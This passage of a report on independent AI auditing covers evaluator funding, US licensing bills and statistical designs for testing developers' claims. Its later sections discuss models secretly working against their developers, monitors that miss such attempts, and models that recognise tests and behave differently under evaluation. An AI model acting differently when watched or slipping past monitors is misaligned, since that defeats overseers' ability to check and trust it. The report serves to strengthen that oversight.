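A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

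The trial tested all four changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reporting improved further when accuracy began to affect pay in the second year, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Even so, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

### How much carries over to AI

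The auditors of Gujarat's plants had to please their customers to keep the work, as would an auditor hired by the AI developer it audits. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a finance study that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Requalification, time limits and the threat of being struck off did not solve the problem in Gujarat, so similar rules for AI auditors may not be enough.

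Repeat checks would work for some AI tests. A second team could give the same version of a model the same dangerous requests and count how often it complied. If each result had a 20 per cent chance of being checked this way, an evaluator who falsified five would face a 67 per cent chance of at least one being checked (1 − 0.8⁵).

A fund could pay evaluators for accuracy on repeatable tests, but judgements about risk cannot be checked this way. When METR found Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees inadequate, no measurement could have shown whether METR was right. Two honest evaluators might disagree, and if a fund paid them more for agreeing, they would have a reason to avoid unusual conclusions. The fund could instead publish disagreements about anything that repeatable tests cannot settle.

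Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas AI has about five leading developers and only a few organisations able to evaluate them, so a lottery would often send the same evaluator back to the same company. Because evaluators specialise, as OpenAI's four assessors do, the fund might have only one or two suitable candidates for a topic. Even a lottery between two evaluators would stop a developer from choosing the friendlier one. But whoever decided which evaluators entered the lottery would have a lot of power, and developers would try to influence that decision.

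The effect on pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI. Plants cleaned up because a regulator could fine or close them. An AI company that faced no penalty would have less reason to act on an honest report, though bad publicity might still persuade it to. A fund makes evaluators more honest, but it doesn't give anyone the power to enforce their findings.

### Finding $20 million a year

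AVERI's goal of $13 million for 14 people over two years comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, a budget of $20 million a year would pay for about 43 people, slightly more than METR employs. There are four main ways to raise that much.

A legislature could vote each year on the institute's funding. This is simple and keeps the institute answerable to elected politicians, but leaves it as exposed to cuts as earlier evidence bodies were.

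An endowment needs far more money at the start. To spend $20 million a year by drawing 4 per cent of the fund, the institute needs $500 million ($20 million ÷ 0.04). If the investments earn 6 per cent and inflation is 2 per cent, the fund earns $30 million in the first year. The institute spends $20 million, and the remaining $10 million raises the fund by 2 per cent, just enough to keep up with inflation. If the investments earn less than 6 per cent for long, the institute has to spend less or slowly use up its capital.

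The Education Endowment Foundation spends its capital as well as its investment returns, which makes independence cheaper but temporary. If investments earn 4 per cent after inflation, about $162 million would give an AI evaluation institute $20 million a year for ten years. That is about a third of the cost of a permanent endowment, but the institute would need to ask for more money within the decade, perhaps from people it had criticised.

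A levy on developers would be tiny relative to their revenue. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a levy of 0.03 per cent on Anthropic alone would raise about $20 million. If all the developers covered by the levy together had revenue of $100 billion, a rate of 0.02 per cent, or $200 per $1 million of sales, would raise the same amount.

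Charging developers a fixed percentage of revenue would make the institute's budget rise and fall with the industry's sales. The law could instead fix the total and split it among developers in proportion to their revenue. If the total were $20 million and three developers earned $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, they would pay $12 million, $6 million and $2 million. No developer could then cut the institute's budget by refusing to cooperate.

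American accounting has a levy of this kind. After several corporate frauds, Congress passed a law in 2002 that put auditors under the supervision of a non-profit corporation. The corporation decides who may audit listed companies and can fine those who do it badly. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the levy funds supervision without removing the original conflict of interest.

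| Source of money | What it takes to provide $20 million a year | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote | A new vote every year | The legislature, or an administration that does not spend the money |
| Levy | About 0.02% of $100 billion in revenue | The legislature, by changing the law, or whoever holds the receipts |
| Permanent endowment | $500 million at the start | Hard to stop once independent trustees hold it |
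| Donations | New gifts as old ones run out | Each donor, when a grant ends |

A levy gives less protection if the money goes to a government department first, because Congress and the White House could then hold it back, as they can with any other budget. To prevent this, the law would need to send the money directly to the institute or to a fund with its own trustees. Public money must be accounted for, so an auditor should still check how the trustees spend it.

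### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn much of the licensed model into law but, unlike Ball's plan, would not let the biggest developers opt out. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three other sponsors and shows the bill waiting in committee.

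The July text covers a "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The developer would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safety plans, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally.

The verifier could see unredacted records and speak to staff. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not negotiate changes before officials saw the report. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out the recommended fixes. The verifier would then have 7 days to judge whether those fixes were enough.

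This is a duty to respond, which the voluntary system lacks. A company that missed a deadline could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Companies would also have to publish the verifier's report within 30 days. They could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to justify doing so, and officials could ask for a review of excessive redactions. But a company's response would go only to the verifier and the government, so customers might still not learn whether it had fixed a weakness.

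The developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill leaves most of the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. A second group of auditors would check each year whether developers were following their own safety plans. For these auditors, the bill itself bans payment that depends on the result, and it bans auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But Gujarat's auditors had a reason to give clean reports even without a bonus for doing so, because the customer could hire another auditor the next year.

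Under the July text, the department could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like Gujarat's repeat visits. It would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the company had ignored the advice. However, the repeat checks would not be random, and verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The main pressure on them would come from the department, which would need enough skilled staff to judge their work.

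The bill could also miss some powerful models. It covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the department could raise that threshold but not lower it. Ball estimates that efficiency improves by about 400 per cent a year, or fivefold. At that pace, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations a year from now would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ today, but the bill would not cover it.

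### The rival bills and Amodei's plan

Trahan published a revised version in November without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What the government would decide |
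|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Whether to block a dangerous model, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | What standards models must meet, and whether to block a release |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act and then a discussion draft, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. The government could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grew. But most of these measures would take 18 months to start,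 and companies could release several new generations of models in the meantime.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work for the government, so developers could not choose them. But evaluation would also depend on one department's budget and political leadership. Under the other two bills, several verifiers could survive a change of government, but developers' ability to choose their own verifiers would remain a problem unless the regulator assigned them.

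In November Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site, and would let the government block risky training. The biggest change for evaluators would be that their access no longer depended on a company's goodwill. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to examine the stronger model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That objection is strongest if developers help to choose the evaluators or design the tests.

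None of these plans is law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. The White House is moving faster on its voluntary accord with the companies. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Many developers may therefore choose their own auditors before Congress decides whether they should be allowed to.

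### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Some opponents of these bills say Congress should first establish how dangerous AI is. Rules based on weak evidence can do harm. A law might require a test that models soon outgrow, as Opus 4.6 outgrew most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Companies would then spend money to pass an uninformative test, and small developers would find that cost hardest to bear.

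*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that AI policy should be guided by evidence and should also help produce more of it. Governments could, for example, encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They could then base stricter rules on what they learned.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry more about delay. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect real risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies hold much of it and choose what to study and publish. Some harms are also hard to measure before they happen. Tobacco companies used calls for more research to put off regulation for decades, although evidence that smoking causes cancer was already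 strong.

Casper and his co-authors propose that governments begin with rules that produce information, and list fifteen goals for them. Such rules might require developers to report incidents, keep records and give outsiders access. Bommasani's group makes similar recommendations. The two groups disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies build, and how suspicious it should be when a company asks for more proof.

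The case for delaying a law on evaluators' access is weak. Congress can require an inspection before it knows whether a model is dangerous, because the inspection could show whether it is. If Congress waited for proof, companies could delay the law by keeping their evidence private. Wrongly blocking a model does much more harm than wrongly requiring an inspection, so blocking needs stronger evidence, which evaluators with access could help supply.

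The same reasoning applies to the choice between the four models, which nobody has compared in AI. A comparison could start with the auditors that companies hire by 31 December. If the government had a second team repeat a random fifth of these auditors' tests, Congress could learn within months how often auditors chosen by developers get the answer wrong.

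## How an institute would check an AI claim, step by step

A second team can repeat an auditor's tests only if the auditor wrote down exactly what the claim was and how it tested it. An institute could make sure of this with a routine of eight steps, most of which earlier evidence bodies have already tried:

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false. The Drug Efficacy Study did this by grading each use of a drug separately.
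2. Decide what evidence would be enough, and publish the plan before testing. The Education Endowment Foundation publishes its evaluators' protocols in advance.
3. Secure access to the product, the records and the staff. NICE gets a drug company's trials and economic model, and has outsiders check both.
4. Test the claim. MDRC showed how to do this by lottery when the claim is about a programme's effects on people. There is no good precedent for testing a product that may recognise the test.
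5. Let the company correct factual errors, as NICE does by publishing drafts for comment.
6. Publish the report with a list of what the company removed. The nearest model is recent, METR's November assessment of Anthropic.
7. Require a response by a deadline. The NHS normally has three months to fund a medicine that NICE recommends, but AI companies that volunteer for evaluation have no comparable duty.
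8. Check again when something changes. Cochrane expects authors to update a review when new trials could change the answer.

### Stating the claim

Nobody can test the claim that a model is safe, but an institute can test the claim that "fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses lead to a harmful answer" once it has defined the terms. If a "use" is a single answer, a model that just meets the limit would give at least one harmful answer in about 1 in 50 conversations of 20 answers each. The institute also has to define harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes users who ask for something harmful, such as ways to hurt themselves, from users who mean no harm but could be harmed, such as someone asking about the dose of a drug. A developer that counted only harmful answers to the first group could report a much lower rate than one that counted both.

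Every test also depends on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify theirs. A developer might assume, for example, that it has thought of all the main threats, that its test tasks resemble the real danger, and that its testers got the model to show its full abilities. They thought developers could not yet justify many such assumptions. If developers write them down anyway, the institute can at least see which assumptions it needs to check.

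Apollo Research has applied this approach to the danger that a model secretly works against its developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

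- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

The pilot that Apollo Research is running at OpenAI covers the same four areas. Each claim needs its own evidence, from training records to logs of the model's everyday work. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that a model never attempted subversion, but no search can fully prove it. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if the company's monitors work well. An evaluator could test the monitors by planting 100 harmless imitations of subversion in the logs. If the monitors caught 80 of them, a real attempt would have about a one in five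 chance of going unnoticed, or more if real attempts were harder to spot.

An evaluator would need to repeat the exercise for each new model, because the result would not hold for long. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

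### Publishing the plan but not the questions

The plan should give the exact claim, the number of test cases, how the institute will choose them, who will judge the answers and which results would support the claim. If the institute published the test questions as well, the developer could train its model to answer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting audits against this kind of gaming and letting auditors choose their own measures rather than simply confirm the ones the company prefers.

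If the questions are secret, the institute could quietly replace them after seeing some results. To rule this out, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. After the test, an outsider could check that the questions match the code.

### Access and the four assurance levels

Companies are more likely to open their records to evaluators who can keep them confidential. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know the model's real name. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR has its security tested at least once a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team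 read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict secrecy agreement.

But access is only a start, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. An evaluator could spend months inside a company reading records the company had selected and never come across the monitor that failed. METR had full details of Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees, and those details showed that the survey was weak evidence. A report should therefore state, for each conclusion, which evidence supports it, who chose that evidence and what the evaluator took on trust.

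Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some private information, with heavy reliance on the company's word | Mainly how one system behaves | Best existing practice |
| 2 | More private information and less reliance on the company's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
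| 3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to detect serious deception by the company | That the company has not misled the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The level an institute needs depends on the claim. Level 1 may be enough to test how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, because the institute can put questions to the chatbot itself. Apollo's claim about internal use would need at least level 2, since the evidence is spread across the company. With the top two levels out of reach, every audit still has to assume that the company is not running a determined deception, and the report should admit this. (Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the scheme.)

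### Testing a claim about rare harm

Suppose the institute runs a number of test cases, *n*, on the chatbot and finds no harmful answers. This is convincing only if a worse model would probably have failed. A model that gives a harmful answer in exactly 1 in 1,000 uses has a 0.999 chance of passing any one case, and a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing all *n* if the cases are independent. After 1,000 cases it still has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record. For 95 per cent confidence, the institute has to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

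0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

If 3,000 independent cases produce no harmful answers, the institute can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 1,000. When no case produces a harmful answer, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

With a single harmful answer, the best estimate of the rate would be 1 in 3,000, still well within the claim, but the upper limit would rise to about 1.6 in 1,000, which exceeds the claimed rate. The institute should then report that it could not confirm the claim, which is different from saying that the claim is false.

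A test that allows one failure needs about 4,750 cases, and the institute has to choose it before testing starts. If it ran 3,000 cases and added 1,750 more after seeing one failure, a model exactly at the limit would have about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5. The longer test is less likely to fail a good model. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 uses would fail the 3,000-case test about 26 per cent of the time, but the 4,750-case test only about 8 per cent.

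All these figures assume that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose 2 per cent of real uses are long, emotional conversations, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer in 1 in 10 of these but in only 1 in 10,000 short exchanges. The overall rate is then about 2 in 1,000, twice what the developer claims. Yet a test of 3,000 short exchanges would probably find nothing wrong, and adding more of them would not help.

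The cases also have to be independent. An institute might write 30 scenarios and have a computer reword each one 100 times. If the chatbot responds in the same way to every version of a scenario, the institute still has just 30 independent cases, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10.

Even a sound result describes only ordinary users, and someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper limit. If the developer also claims that its safeguards stop determined attackers,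 the institute should test that claim separately by hiring skilled people to attack the safeguards.

### Testing a claim about an AI tutor

A company selling an AI tutor to schools might claim that it raises maths scores by 0.1 standard deviations. The institute would first have to establish which version of the tutor, which pupils and what comparison the company means. Given the results of the Turkish trial, it should also insist on an exam that pupils take without AI.

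A lottery then gives the tutor to half the pupils. With *n* pupils in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average scores is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the claim is true. Because 80 per cent of estimates fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true effect, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

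0.1 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570

The trial therefore needs about 1,570 pupils in each group, if each pupil has a separate place in the draw. In practice the institute would probably assign whole classes, because a teacher plans one lesson for everybody and pupils with the tutor might share it with friends. But classmates have the same teacher and tend to do well or badly together, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. To make up for this, the institute has to multiply the number of pupils by

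1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of pupils in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils in a class and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, and each group needs about 5,340 pupils in 214 classes. If ρ is 0.2, each group needs about 9,100 pupils. Taking account of pupils' earlier test scores can reduce these numbers considerably. If earlier scores explain half the variation, both within classes and between them, the trial needs only half as many pupils.

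A trial of this size can show that the tutor works, but it can't confirm the company's exact figure. An estimate of 0.1 would have a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.17. To narrow that range to 0.07 to 0.13, the institute would need about 8,500 pupils in each group, even if it drew them individually. An institute with a limited budget should settle for checking whether the gain justifies the tutor's price, and say plainly that it did not verify the advertised figure.

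### When the model recognises the test

The trial would take place in real lessons. Tests of a developer's claim usually rely on invented cases, and a model that detects one may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers running drug trials often don't tell patients which treatment they are getting, because knowing could change how they feel or what they report. AI evaluators have to hide the trial itself from the model, which is harder.

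Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that this is already a practical problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on its tests of models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article about the findings by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

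A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion changed what the model did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and this affected a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

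It is not obvious whether a safety test will overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A model that wrongly guesses a test's purpose may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

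Tests of a claim about rare harm could mislead if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of 3,000 cases and behaved perfectly in all of those, only the other 120 would provide evidence about real use. Finding no harmful answers in those 120 would show only that the rate of harmful answers was below about 1 in 40. This is a worst case, since AISI's figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour, but more cases of the same kind would not settle whether it had.

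An evaluator with enough access can alter the model's internal activity to suppress the signs that it suspects a test, then see whether its behaviour gets worse. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have this kind of access because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The evaluator can also take a random sample of real conversations, with users' names removed, and count the harmful answers. This deals with both unrealistic test cases and the model's ability to recognise a test, though for a new model the only conversations available may be those of the company's own staff. Sampling is also no use for harms so serious that one occurrence would be too many.

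If the institute has only the 3,000 invented cases, it should report that it found no harmful answers, give the share of cases in which the model showed signs of suspecting a test, and state that the rate in real use remains unknown. It should not call the claim verified. If a random sample of 3,000 real conversations also contained no harmful answers, the institute could support the claim for the model version, users and period sampled. AISI has taken a similar view of outside testing in general, as a way to check companies' claims but not yet to certify that a system is safe.

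### Corrections, redactions and replies

Before publication, the company should have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out factual errors and supply evidence for its corrections. The institute should refuse to extend this period without a good reason, because Upjohn used its extra 120 days to collect letters from doctors. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct mistakes without influencing the conclusions. The simplest way to do this is for the institute to make every change itself and publish a list of the company's requests and the institute's decisions.

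METR followed a looser procedure for the summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. METR could have refused changes it disagreed with, but readers cannot tell which words came from Anthropic.

The list should give the subject of each redacted passage, the company's reason for removing it, and whether a conclusion depends on it. An entry might read "two pages on training methods; trade secrets; important to the estimate of speed". The full report should still reach someone who can act on it. Brundage and colleagues would send it to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators.

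The company should then have a deadline, such as 30 days, to say whether it accepts each finding, what it will change and by when. The institute should publish the replies and mark any that are missing. Without a law, the institute can only embarrass a company that stays silent, but large customers have more power. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, and the purchase contracts could also require companies to answer the findings.

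### Checking again

A finding about one version of a model may be wrong about the next. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that a finding expire automatically when an important condition no longer applies. They propose thorough reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automated checks of things that change daily, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to let embedded evaluators investigate significant incidents of real-world harm.

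For the chatbot, the conditions would include the version of the model, the safeguards and the mix of users. A company knows when it has changed the model or the safeguards, but changes among users are easier to miss. If long, emotional conversations grew from 2 per cent of uses to 4 per cent, the rate of harmful answers would roughly double, even though the company had not changed the chatbot. The institute should therefore draw a fresh sample of real conversations at regular intervals, without telling the company which days it will choose. Gujarat's inspectors kept auditors honest in a similar way, by returning to the factories unannounced.
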